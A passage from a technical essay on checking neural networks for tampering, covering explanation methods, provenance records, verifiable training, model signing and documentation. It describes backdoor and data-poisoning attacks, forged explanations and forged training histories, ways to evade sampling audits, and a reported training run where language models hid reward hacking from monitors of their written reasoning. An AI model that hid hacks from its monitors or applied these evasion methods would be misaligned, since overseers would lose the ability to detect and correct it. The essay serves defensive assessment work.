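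To remedy this, they generate a filling for each network, designed to activate none of the features in its second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off but is awkward for a security assessor, who would be using the suspect network to build the test.

### The disagreement problem

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, use the term "disagreement problem" for the fact that one decision can have several different explanations. It arises even in a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a recogniser computes

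score = 2 · red + 4 · lettering + 5 · corners

and a photograph of a partly hidden stop sign has these values:

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red colour | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| White lettering | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Corners | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |

The gradient, or the change in the score per unit of change in a feature, ranks corners first. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives the feature's contribution to the total score of 4.4, which ranks red first. The two rankings are exact opposites, and both are correct. The gradient shows that uncovering the corners would make the sign easier to recognise, while the contributions show that the colour contributed most to the present score.

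Which method does better also depends on the test. If the tester deletes features by setting them to zero, removing red lowers the score by 1.8 and removing corners lowers it by only 1.0, so gradient × input does better. If the tester instead adds random noise averaging 0.5 to a feature and measures how far the score moves, corners move it by 2.5 and red by 1.0, so the gradient does better. Picard and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for linear models. When deleted features are set to zero, gradient × input is among the methods with the best possible deletion score. With uniform noise, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

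Another common test, completeness, requires the importance scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the given input and its output on a neutral one. In the example, this difference is 4.4. The gradient × input scores add up to 4.4, while the gradients add up to 11. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods with completeness built in always pass this test. A buyer can therefore learn from the result which kind of method the developer used, but little about the particular explanation.

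A measure called infidelity gives the opposite verdict. The tester applies random changes I to the input and checks how well the importance scores φ predict the effect:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

If all three features fall by 0.1, the score falls by 1.1. The gradient predicts this drop exactly, while gradient × input predicts a drop of 0.44. So even for a model with three features and no hidden layers, a developer could cite two respectable tests in support of whichever explanation they preferred.

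Tests on real networks also give mixed results. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares explanation methods on many measures. In one comparison, with about 1,480 examples, one method scored better on an insertion test and a measure called monotonicity correlation. Its rival scored better on two measures of overlap between the map and the object, and on a check that the map changes when the tester asks about a different class. Other measures found no reliable difference.

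### Checks with a known answer

Even without a known correct explanation to compare against, a tester can check an explanation method by breaking the network on purpose. In 2018, Adebayo and co-authors replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, step by step. In a second test, they trained a network on random labels, so that it could not learn anything real about the classes. A faithful explanation should look quite different after these changes. According to Picard and colleagues, the checks exposed methods whose maps depended only on the input image. A program that only traces outlines would fail in the same way, however good its pictures look. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) conclude in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* that judging explanations by eye can favour whatever people find compelling.

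Failing a randomisation check is strong evidence against an explanation method, but passing is much weaker evidence for it, because a saliency map can change with the model's parameters and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Osman and co-authors used computer-generated scenes of simple objects to check explanations against a reference. When a question to the network concerns one object, the reference marks that object's pixels as the ones that should matter. But a network might get the right answer from the object's shadow, and an explanation map that faithfully showed this would score badly. Planted backdoors provide a better reference, because if a network reads a stop sign as a speed limit only when a yellow note is present, the note must have affected the result.

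Experimenters can test methods that study a network's internals by changing an internal feature and observing the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a popular method that uses a formula from game theory to divide a model's output among its inputs. Here the inputs were features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a network. The experimenters altered 116 of these features one by one and compared the effects with SHAP's scores.

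The correlation between a feature's importance according to SHAP and its measured importance was 0.26 with a linear classifier and 0.28 with a small neural network. Both are weak, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. SHAP was useless for predicting whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The linear classifier's own weights did better at this, with a correlation of 0.41. An inspector could use SHAP to decide which features to look at first, but would have to test each one before drawing a conclusion. The hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted also provided known answers to check against, and tools that read the models' internals did little better on that test.

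### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues think the trouble with measuring whether an explanation is "faithful" lies in the word itself, which leaves three choices open. The tester has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Reasonable people can choose differently, so the tester has to justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation.

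Shanklin and colleagues use an example from consumer credit. American lenders who refuse a loan must by law tell the applicant the principal reasons. One bank has proposed choosing these reasons with a method related to SHAP, which ranks possible notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the reasons in them. The researchers found that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure but leaves others unresolved.

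The same approach would help in a search for tampering, where a tester compares the sign as the camera saw it with the same sign without whatever an attacker may have added. The tester should therefore replace a sticky note with the red paint underneath it, not with black pixels or noise. This settles the choice of replacement quite well for the stop sign, but it is harder to apply to a trigger that nobody has thought of, because the tester doesn't know what to remove.

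Unless a certifier fixes the measure in advance, the developer can pick the one on which its product does best. It can also run several explanation methods and show the assessor the most reassuring result, without falsifying anything. Goethals and colleagues therefore treat disagreement between explanations as a manipulation risk as well as a scientific nuisance.

### What an attacker can change

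More active forms of manipulation are possible too. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, sort them by what the attacker is able to alter:

| What the attacker alters | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| The input | An image that looks unchanged gets the same classification but a completely different saliency map |
| The model | The network swaps the explanations for two classes, or produces the same map for every image |
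| The whole system | A biased model makes the decisions while an unbiased substitute supplies the explanations |

They also sort attacks by goal. An attacker may change only the explanation, for instance to hide that a model discriminates. Another attack changes only the prediction. For the stop sign with the yellow note, the recogniser would report a speed limit of 100 while the map looked like the one for a clean sign. A third kind of attack changes both, so that the explanation misleads the investigator. Baniecki and Biecek list backdoors of all three kinds among the ten most common attacks on explanations in their survey of more than 50 papers.

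Attacks that preserve the explanation weaken the BSI case most, because they deceive the people who use explanations to look for tampering. A sticker that changes a network's answer normally shows up brightly on a saliency map because it contributed so much to the result. But Noppel and Wressnegger describe stickers designed to change the answer without showing up on the map. They also note that attackers who forge heat maps can get past a defence that uses them to locate and remove backdoor triggers in images. Grouping explanations to find suspicious training images also depends on accurate explanations, though the two researchers leave open how easily poisoned data could fool this method.

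Baniecki and Biecek report the view that explanations are fragile because the underlying networks are themselves vulnerable to small changes. If so, repairing the explanation method alone would not be enough.

### Passing the customer's tests

An attacker who manipulates a model has to get it past whoever checks it before use. Noppel and Wressnegger define two standards that such a model might meet. Let F be an honestly trained classifier and F̃ the manipulated one. The manipulated model is ε-accurate if its accuracy on test data is at most ε below that of the honest model:

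accuracy(F) − accuracy(F̃) ≤ ε

The two models are ε-agreeing if they give different answers on at most a share ε of inputs:

1 − Pr[F(x) = F̃(x)] ≤ ε

Agreement covers wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose the original and manipulated models each classify 90 of 100 photographs correctly but misclassify different ones. The manipulated model is then ε-accurate even with ε = 0. But the two models disagree on 20 photographs, so on this sample they are ε-agreeing only if ε is at least 0.2.

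Measuring agreement with an honest model would therefore reveal more to a customer than comparing accuracy, but customers rarely have such a model. And an attacker who controls the whole system can achieve perfect agreement by running the honest model for the predictions and forging only the explanations, so no test of the predictions can reveal the forgery.

An assessor who receives the model and computes the explanations independently can rule out a separate model used only to supply them. This doesn't help if the developer has trained the network itself to produce misleading explanation maps.

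### One phrase, several guarantees

Defenders would like explanations that stay put when someone makes a small change to the input. Here again, the terminology gets in the way. Noppel and Wressnegger found that authors use the phrase "attributional robustness" for different guarantees. In one version, an explanation may change only in proportion to the input:

distance between explanations ≤ K · distance between inputs

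One guarantee limits the change in an explanation to K times the change in the input. Another requires the explanations of two inputs to lie within a distance ε of each other, provided that the inputs are within a distance δ and the model puts them in the same class. Suppose K is 2, ε is 0.2, and an attacker changes the input by 0.001, which is within δ. The first guarantee limits the change in the explanation to 0.002. The second allows a change of 0.2, and sets no limit if the class changes. A supplier could truthfully advertise either guarantee under the same name.

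The exception for changes of class is reasonable because explaining why a picture shows a dog answers a different question from explaining why it shows a cat, so the explanations ought to look different. But this leads to a dilemma that better definitions do not remove. If the defender forces explanations to stay the same under small changes, an attacker who flips the prediction also gets an unchanged, innocent-looking explanation. Forcing the explanation to change whenever the prediction does helps an attacker who wants to change both. A certifier would have to decide which attacker matters most before asking for robust explanations.

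One practical defence is to combine several explanation methods, since an attack on one often fails against the others. Noppel and Wressnegger caution that attacks do transfer to some extent between related methods, or when the attacker aims for transfer. Voting among several sign recognisers has much the same problem. The disagreement problem weakens the defence further, because methods that differ on honest inputs cannot provide a useful sign of an attack by differing. Averaging their outputs also produces an explanation whose meaning is hard to state. In the three-feature example, the average would mix a rate of change with a contribution to the score.

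### BSI's doubts in 2025

BSI's white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (January 2025) notes that Europe's data-protection law and AI Act both create a need to assess AI products, and that people often present explanation methods as the solution. It describes these methods as useful for research and for improving models in industry, but questions whether they can be used securely and reliably in assessment procedures and consumer protection. The problems include disagreement between methods and the ease of manipulating them, according to a summary by the industry network Silicon Saxony, *BSI: White paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published* (2025). BSI wanted experts on the committees working out how to apply the AI Act to know about these limits.

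Berghoff and colleagues already had doubts about explanation methods in 2020, even though they hoped that explanations would expose weaknesses in networks, so the white paper is less of a retreat than it seems. The bigger change is in who uses the explanations. A developer who studies a saliency map to improve a network has no reason to forge it, but a company that submits explanations to an assessor does, because it wants to pass.

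This also accounts for some of the more optimistic advice in Germany. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Nachvollziehbare KI* (2025), a German-language white paper on traceable AI, encourages companies to use explanation methods more, for example to improve communication between departments and to stand out from competitors. That is reasonable advice inside a company, where everyone wants the product to work. People closer to inspection take a view more like BSI's. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, who work at a Fraunhofer institute and a TÜV company, report in *A View on Vulnerabilites* that weaknesses in explanation methods raise concerns about security, reliability and trust.

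An assessor can still use explanations to find possible faults to test. If a map highlights a yellow note on a stop sign, the assessor can remove the note, photograph the sign again and see whether the model's answer changes. This test is convincing even if the map was poor. A map that shows nothing suspicious gives the assessor nothing similar to test, so its value depends entirely on whether it is faithful to the model and has not been manipulated. BSI's doubts therefore apply most strongly to using explanations as evidence that a system is safe.

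### What happened when training penalised written reasoning

Explanations can also be misleading even when the developer is honest. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. One form of cheating is reward hacking, in which a model in training earns a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety work on its new model. At the same time, Google disclosed the results of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% rarer, while signs of hacking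 in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen the problem shrink by more than half while it was growing. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the hacks go silent, but two small runs are weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

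A model produces written reasoning on the way to its answer, so this reasoning is not a post-hoc explanation. But the same thing could happen to saliency maps. Noppel and Wressnegger discuss training methods that reward a network when its explanations match what people consider correct, for example when the map highlights the object and not the background. The network may learn to rely on the object, or it may learn only to produce maps that highlight it. The second outcome is hard to distinguish from deliberate forgery. If a certifier published a minimum score for explanations, every developer would have a reason to train for that score.

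Cheng adds that models differ in how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. An older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better than all the current models on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not yet exist.

### Interpretable models and certified explanations

Defenders of interpretability can reply that most of these failures concern explanations added to a finished, opaque model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training models so that faithful explanations are possible from the start, and splits faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires that the importance scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated kind of change to the model's inputs or internal states. Validity requires that the developer trained the model to handle changes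 of that kind.

Validity addresses the weakness that Picard and colleagues found in deletion tests. If the developer hid random parts of the input during training, a tester can hide parts without giving the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on. The definition also means that two testers can disagree and both be right if they make different kinds of change, because they are checking different claims.

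An assessor can check agreement by experiment, but validity depends on what the developer did during training, so the assessor needs trustworthy training records or has to repeat some of that work. Built-in explanations can also mislead, as the swapped prototypes and the concept models with meaningless labels showed. But they remove the need for a separate explanation program, which is one of the easiest parts of the system to forge.

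Another kind of protection is to certify an explanation, which means proving that it stays stable when the input changes slightly. Noppel and Wressnegger describe two ways to do this. The first applies to networks whose only non-linear function is ReLU. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and behaves like a linear model within each one, so its gradient there is constant. A program can calculate how far an input can move without leaving its region, and a plain gradient explanation provably does not change within that distance. The second method, randomised smoothing, can guarantee with high probability that a certain share of the most important features stays the same under small changes.

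Proven guarantees about explanations, like those about predictions, cover only small changes to one input. A guarantee for plain gradients does not automatically extend to the methods people use in practice, some of which differ only in taking absolute values and adding up the colour channels. Guarantees for single inputs also cannot always be combined into one for the whole system, because a distance that suits one input may be too large for another.

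An explanation can be provably stable without being faithful. A program that returned the same picture for every photograph would be stable, since no attacker could alter its output by changing the photograph. But it would fail the randomisation check, so a certifier who accepts proofs of stability still has to test whether the explanation depends on the network.

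## Can documentation show that a model was not tampered with?

An assessor who does not trust explanations of a network can look at the records of how its developers made it. Suppose the supplier of a traffic-sign recogniser hands over two files. One contains a hash of every training photograph, the settings of the training program and a digital signature. The other is a written account of where the photographs came from and how staff corrected wrong labels. The assessor can check the first file by recomputing the hashes and repeating some of the training, but cannot check the written account by computation and has to believe it or send someone to investigate.

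The file of hashes is a provenance record, and the written account is descriptive documentation. The BSI authors asked for both.

### Sealing a training run

One of the three BSI authors worked out a provenance record in detail, using only standard cryptography. As Berghoff (2020) describes it in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, it works like this:

1. The developer numbers the training photographs and computes a hash of each one.
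2. The developer logs everything else that determines the result: the network's structure and initial weights, the loss function, the optimisation method, the other settings, the seeds from which the program generates its random numbers, and the photographs used at each step.
3. A program arranges all this in a hash tree. It hashes the entries in groups, then hashes the groups' hashes together, and continues until a single root hash remains.
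4. The developer signs the root hash with a private key.
5. An auditor later checks the signature, recomputes the root hash, compares the photographs with their hashes and repeats the training. If this produces the same final weights, the record is correct.

The tree saves work when an auditor wants to check only one item. To show that a photograph belongs to a record of a million photographs, the developer needs to supply only about 20 other hashes. Berghoff adds that developers can protect earlier stages in the same way, including the transfer of sensor data and the selection and editing of images.

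If the auditor repeats the training and gets the same weights, this shows that the developer used exactly these photographs and settings and that nobody changed the weights afterwards. If an employee had edited the finished weights to plant a backdoor, or had added 500 undeclared photographs, the auditor would get different weights and detect the tampering. But if stop signs with yellow notes were already in the dataset when the developer hashed it, the auditor would reproduce the backdoor. Berghoff notes that somebody still has to establish separately that the data are not poisoned.

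### Repeating only part of the training

A full repetition costs as much as the original run, and the developer may not want to show anyone the whole dataset. Berghoff therefore proposes saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training. The auditor picks some intervals at random and repeats only those. If there are m intervals, the developer has falsified a of them and the auditor checks v, the chance that the auditor misses every false one is roughly

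p ≈ (1 − a/m)^v ≈ exp(−a · v/m)

In Berghoff's example, the training is divided into 2,500 intervals. The developer has falsified 5 of them, and the auditor checks 50. The auditor has about a 90% chance of missing the fraud. If only one interval were false, that chance would be 98%, and the auditor would have to repeat 95% of the training to have a 95% chance of catching it.

An attacker may need only one interval, since the developer can also lie about how many steps it contained. The log might show an ordinary number of steps when the developer actually ran far more and fed the network a large amount of poisoned data. Only repeating that interval would reveal the lie. The auditor could concentrate on intervals in which the weights changed unusually fast, but Berghoff points out that the attacker could falsify the neighbouring checkpoints too, making the change look gradual.

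### Why training runs do not repeat exactly

Berghoff's check assumes that the same data and settings always produce the same weights. On most systems they do not, because computers round, and the rounded result of a sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, then does the same after adding the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips group the numbers differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further causes: some chips round once when they multiply and add, others round twice, and the same seed gives different random numbers on different processors. Even the smallest difference in the weights changes their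 hash, so an honest developer would fail the check.

Developers can force their machines to add numbers in a fixed order, but this can slow them down. *DASH* (2026) reports that doing this for attention, one of the main computations in a language model, can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, though better scheduling recovers part of the loss. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end, so the slowdown is evidently acceptable even for large models.

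Determinism means only that the same machine gives the same result each time. An auditor with different chips needs results that also match across hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reproduced training runs between any two of three types of NVIDIA card. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further with a language model of 1.6 billion parameters, publishing its training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor or a consumer graphics card and should get exactly the same bits.

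Training this way was about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software. Partly for this reason, the model was trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and did worse on benchmarks. Gensyn's arithmetic library is also proprietary, so auditors who replay a step with it are trusting the company's software as well as its log. Since no single auditor can feasibly replay the whole run, Gensyn relies on many volunteers to replay different parts. Until they have covered every step, nobody can rule out an undeclared change in the rest.

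### Accepting a near match

An auditor can avoid the cost of exact repetition by allowing for rounding. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a scheme mainly to settle disputes over stolen models. The trainer saves checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. A verifier starts from a checkpoint W_t, repeats k steps and accepts the result W′_(t+k) if it is close enough to the trainer's own:

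d(W_(t+k), W′_(t+k)) < δ

Here d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. A thief has the final weights but no training history, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking a convincing history would take at least as much computation as training. To save computation, their verifier repeats only the largest updates.

A year later, a team that included several of the same researchers showed how to forge training histories that passed verification with a fraction of the computation earlier forgeries needed (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*). The tolerance δ leaves room for forged updates, and nobody understands training noise precisely enough to set it well. An earlier attack placed fake checkpoints between an invented start and the stolen weights, so close together that each difference fell below δ. A verifier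 could stop that attack by choosing shorter intervals between checkpoints, but this would not stop the newer attacks. Checking only the largest updates is also a weakness, because an attacker can control which updates are largest.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) examines whether the developer trained on the declared data, which is closer to the question of tampering. The verifier repeats a few segments of the training and runs tests that need less compute on all segments. One such test relies on the tendency of a model to briefly memorize the data it was just trained on better than other data. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the batch that the developer claims to have just used, the claim is probably false.

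Such checks are better at detecting declared data that the developer left out of training than undeclared data that somebody added. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can show the expected memory of every declared document and still have learned from undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that these methods have had only limited testing, and that an attacker might tamper with the training code instead of the data. In *PoTS* (2025), the auditor checks steps during training to detect backdoors early. This method also needs a tolerance, which the auditor sets by repeating training and measuring how much the results vary.

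Liu and Sharma's system combines a fingerprint of the weights at every training step with an exact replay of about 1% of steps, chosen at random. It made training a model of 2 billion parameters take at most 19% longer. In their tests, it almost always detected undeclared data in the quantities that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. However, the trainer controls the computers that run the system, so the practical version relies on a small, deliberately obscured program to sign the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge this program's behaviour or extract its code. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, the use they built the system for, but it is risky if the trainer is a well-funded saboteur with months to study the program.

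### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust either the trainer or the machine. It lets a verifier confirm that a computation was carried out correctly without seeing the secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. The proof then shows that training on the committed data leads to the committed weights, and anyone can verify it in seconds.

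Producing the proof is the hard part, because it has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. For a model of 7 billion parameters, a single step runs through about 2.9 terabytes of memory. In 2023, *zkDL* needed less than a second per training update, but for a network of only 10 million parameters. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

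This is already practical for a short fine-tuning run. A thousand steps at three minutes each would take 50 hours, which a company might well accept for a medical or military product. Training from scratch would take much longer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16. At that rate, 10,000 iterations would take 104 days.

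Liang and colleagues have the developer prove what score a language model gets on texts chosen by an auditor. The auditor chooses the texts only after the developer has committed to the finished model, so the developer cannot tailor the model to them. For a model of 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof makes the test score unusually trustworthy, but the test could still miss a backdoor.

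Keeping the training data secret also makes poisoning harder to detect. If a developer proves that the training was correct without revealing the photographs, an auditor cannot check them for signs of poisoning, such as the yellow sticky notes, unless the developer also proves something about the data themselves.

### Signatures and bills of materials

A finished model may pass through a sharing platform, a reseller and a company's internal servers before anyone uses it. A signature lets the last recipient check that the files are the ones the supplier released. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for hashing every file in a model's folder and signing the result. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but operators must still check the signature manually when a service downloads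 a model, and the signature gives no protection if they skip this check.

A signature can travel with a file, so it can be useful even when the platform hosting the file has good security of its own. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that the platform's controls do not automatically extend to copies on mirrors, on other hosts or on a disk carried into an isolated network.

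A signature can only reveal changes to the files it covers. Developers often sign only a language model's weights and not its templates, the small text files that wrap the user's request before the model reads it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the unsigned files, so the signature on the weights stays valid. Signing the whole package and checking the signature when the model is used prevents this attack. However, a supplier who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the backdoored model.

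A bill of materials for AI, which lists what went into a model, contains both kinds of documentation. The format in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) has fields for a hash of the model, which a recipient can check, and a description of the training data's source, which the recipient can only read. Most fields in the scheme from *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) are descriptive, such as the model's purpose, licences and a contact address.

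In an emergency, the hash is more useful than the descriptive fields. If a model turns out to have a backdoor, a company that keeps AI bills of materials can search them for the model's hash and find every product that contains the model. The descriptive fields are only as reliable as their source. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used a program that fills in a bill from whatever the developer has published on Hugging Face, then checked that each file had the right format. A false statement would pass that check and look more official than before.

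### What a sample can catch

None of these records shows that the data were clean, so someone has to look at the data. The BSI authors wanted the checker to have at least a sample of the original data. The fewer poisoned items an attacker needs, the larger that sample must be.

The best evidence on this question comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also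 mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned already trained models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Suppose, then, that a dataset of a million items contains 250 poisoned ones. An auditor who picks n items at random finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00025)^n

| Items inspected | Chance of including a poisoned one |
|---|---|
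| 1,000 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 71% |
| 12,000 | 95% |
| 20,000 | 99% |

A sample of 1,000 items misses the poison nearly four times out of five. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 12,000 items, which is tedious but possible. This approach is impractical for the largest model in the study, whose 260 billion tokens would make about 155 million documents if clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones. A sample of 1,000 would then have a 0.16% chance of including a poisoned document, and a 95% chance would require reading 1.8 million. At one minute per document, that would take about 15 years of full-time work. The auditor's work grows in proportion to the dataset because the attacker doesn't need more poisoned documents for a larger one.

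The figures in the table also depend on the auditor recognising every poisoned item on sight. Gibberish is easy to spot, but if the poisoned items look normal and the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one among 1,000 inspected items falls from 22% to 12%. However, an auditor who finds one poisoned document can search all the others for the same trigger by computer, so finding one may be enough to uncover the rest.

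A provenance record can greatly improve these odds by narrowing the search. Suppose 990,000 of the million items come from the company's own cameras and 10,000 from a website that anyone can edit. If the attacker could reach only the website, all 250 poisoned items are among those 10,000, and an auditor needs to inspect only about 120 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. This is a strong reason to record the source of every item. Provenance records help less with language models because so much of their training text comes from the open web. The 250-document study cites an estimate that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

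Auditors who replay training steps can calculate their chance of missing undeclared data in a similar way. At the batch size that Gensyn mostly used, its run took about 85,000 steps. If a trainer had spread 250 undeclared documents over 250 different steps, replaying a random 1% of steps would have missed all of them 8% of the time. If the trainer had packed them into 25 steps, the replay would have missed them all 78% of the time. Liu and Sharma spread the data evenly in their tests, so their high detection rates do not apply to data packed into a few steps. Packing might require more documents, since the 250-document study found that models learn a backdoor less efficiently when a batch contains a high share of poisoned documents.

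The figure of 250 comes from a very simple backdoor, and more complicated behaviour may require more examples. Another backdoor in the study made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant.

### Documents that people have to believe

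Datasheets and model cards are standard forms of descriptive documentation. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how people collected it and what it leaves out. A model card describes a model's intended use, training data, test results and limitations. Developers publish thousands of model cards on Hugging Face.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) recorded which sections developers had filled in across 32,000 model cards and how many words they had written. Smaller studies looked more closely at the content. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) compared each section's content with its title in 378 cards. On average, only 17.38% of sections had content that matched the title, while 8.79% were empty and 2.3% contained something else. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that the information was often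 vague, and that popular models on Hugging Face were no better documented than obscure ones.

Developers seem more willing to describe how they built a model than how it works or fails. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability.

For the largest developers, there is a more demanding measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that make large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The researchers ask each company for a report, collect public information on those that do not provide one, and let the companies respond to their scores. In the most recent edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies:

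| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney had the year's lowest score, 14. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. It fell partly because the 2025 edition covered different companies, used new indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, as Stanford CRFM explains in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies were especially reluctant to disclose their training data, the information a defender needs most.

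All these studies measure completeness, but a complete document can be false. A supplier could fill in every section of a model card and lie about the training data, and neither a word count nor a comparison of the text with the section's title would reveal the lie. The transparency index is a stricter measure because people judge whether each disclosure is specific enough, but it still rewards disclosure without auditing the companies' data centres. Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers, so some of the difference between 78 and 15 reflects the effort companies put into reporting.

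Complete model cards are also becoming easier to produce. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write the card from the developer's paper and files. This is a sensible way to save time and may well produce better cards than a tired engineer would. But a complete card may soon no longer show even that someone took the trouble to write it.

A document can also be complete and true and still be useless to a defender. The transparency index includes a question about a company's five largest sources for each way of acquiring data. An honest answer is very useful to researchers and copyright holders, but it would not help a defender find 250 documents that make up 0.00016% of the text. A list of a million hashes could expose a substituted file, even though it would be unreadable and earn few points for clarity.

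Descriptions are most useful to an assessor when their claims can be checked against other evidence. If a card lists one supplier for all photographs but the provenance record contains files from another, the assessor has a reason to investigate. A signed description also makes someone answerable for it, especially where the law requires one. That may deter an honest company from being careless, but it will not deter a saboteur who expects to be gone before being found out, or an employee who tampers with the model without the company's knowledge.

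### Do records help attackers?

A company might object that documentation helps attackers. An attacker can use a list of data sources to find out which website to poison. A description of the network's structure and training makes it easier to build a surrogate model for preparing adversarial examples.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a defence must not depend on a secret design, provides most of the answer. If the recogniser's safety depends on nobody knowing which website supplied its photographs, it is not safe, and the company would do better to check the photographs than to hide their source. By the same principle, Liu and Sharma's obscured signing program is a weak point, because it fails once a trainer works out what is inside it.

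But the principle allows some things to be kept secret. The private key that signs a provenance record must stay secret, because anyone who has it can sign a forged record. The auditor's choice of steps to replay and the test texts in the scheme by Liang and colleagues must stay secret until the developer has committed to the record. Otherwise a dishonest developer could behave honestly only on the steps and texts that will be checked.

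The reply also fails for secrets that belong to other people. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records just because a determined thief might get them anyway. Some hashes can also reveal private information. Berghoff notes that the hashes higher up in the tree reveal nothing about the data. But if the developer publishes a list of hashes of individual records, anyone who has an exact copy of a record can hash it and check the list to learn for certain whether the developer trained on it. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

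Publishing documentation is harder to justify when it describes weaknesses that the owner cannot yet repair. If an operator publishes that a certain pattern of stickers defeats the recogniser, attackers don't have to find the pattern themselves, and retraining the network and updating every car may take months. Software companies usually tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public, and the same order makes sense here. The developer can show the full record only to an assessor and publish its signed root hash, which doesn't reveal the contents but makes later changes detectable.

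## What level of these properties should a certifier accept?

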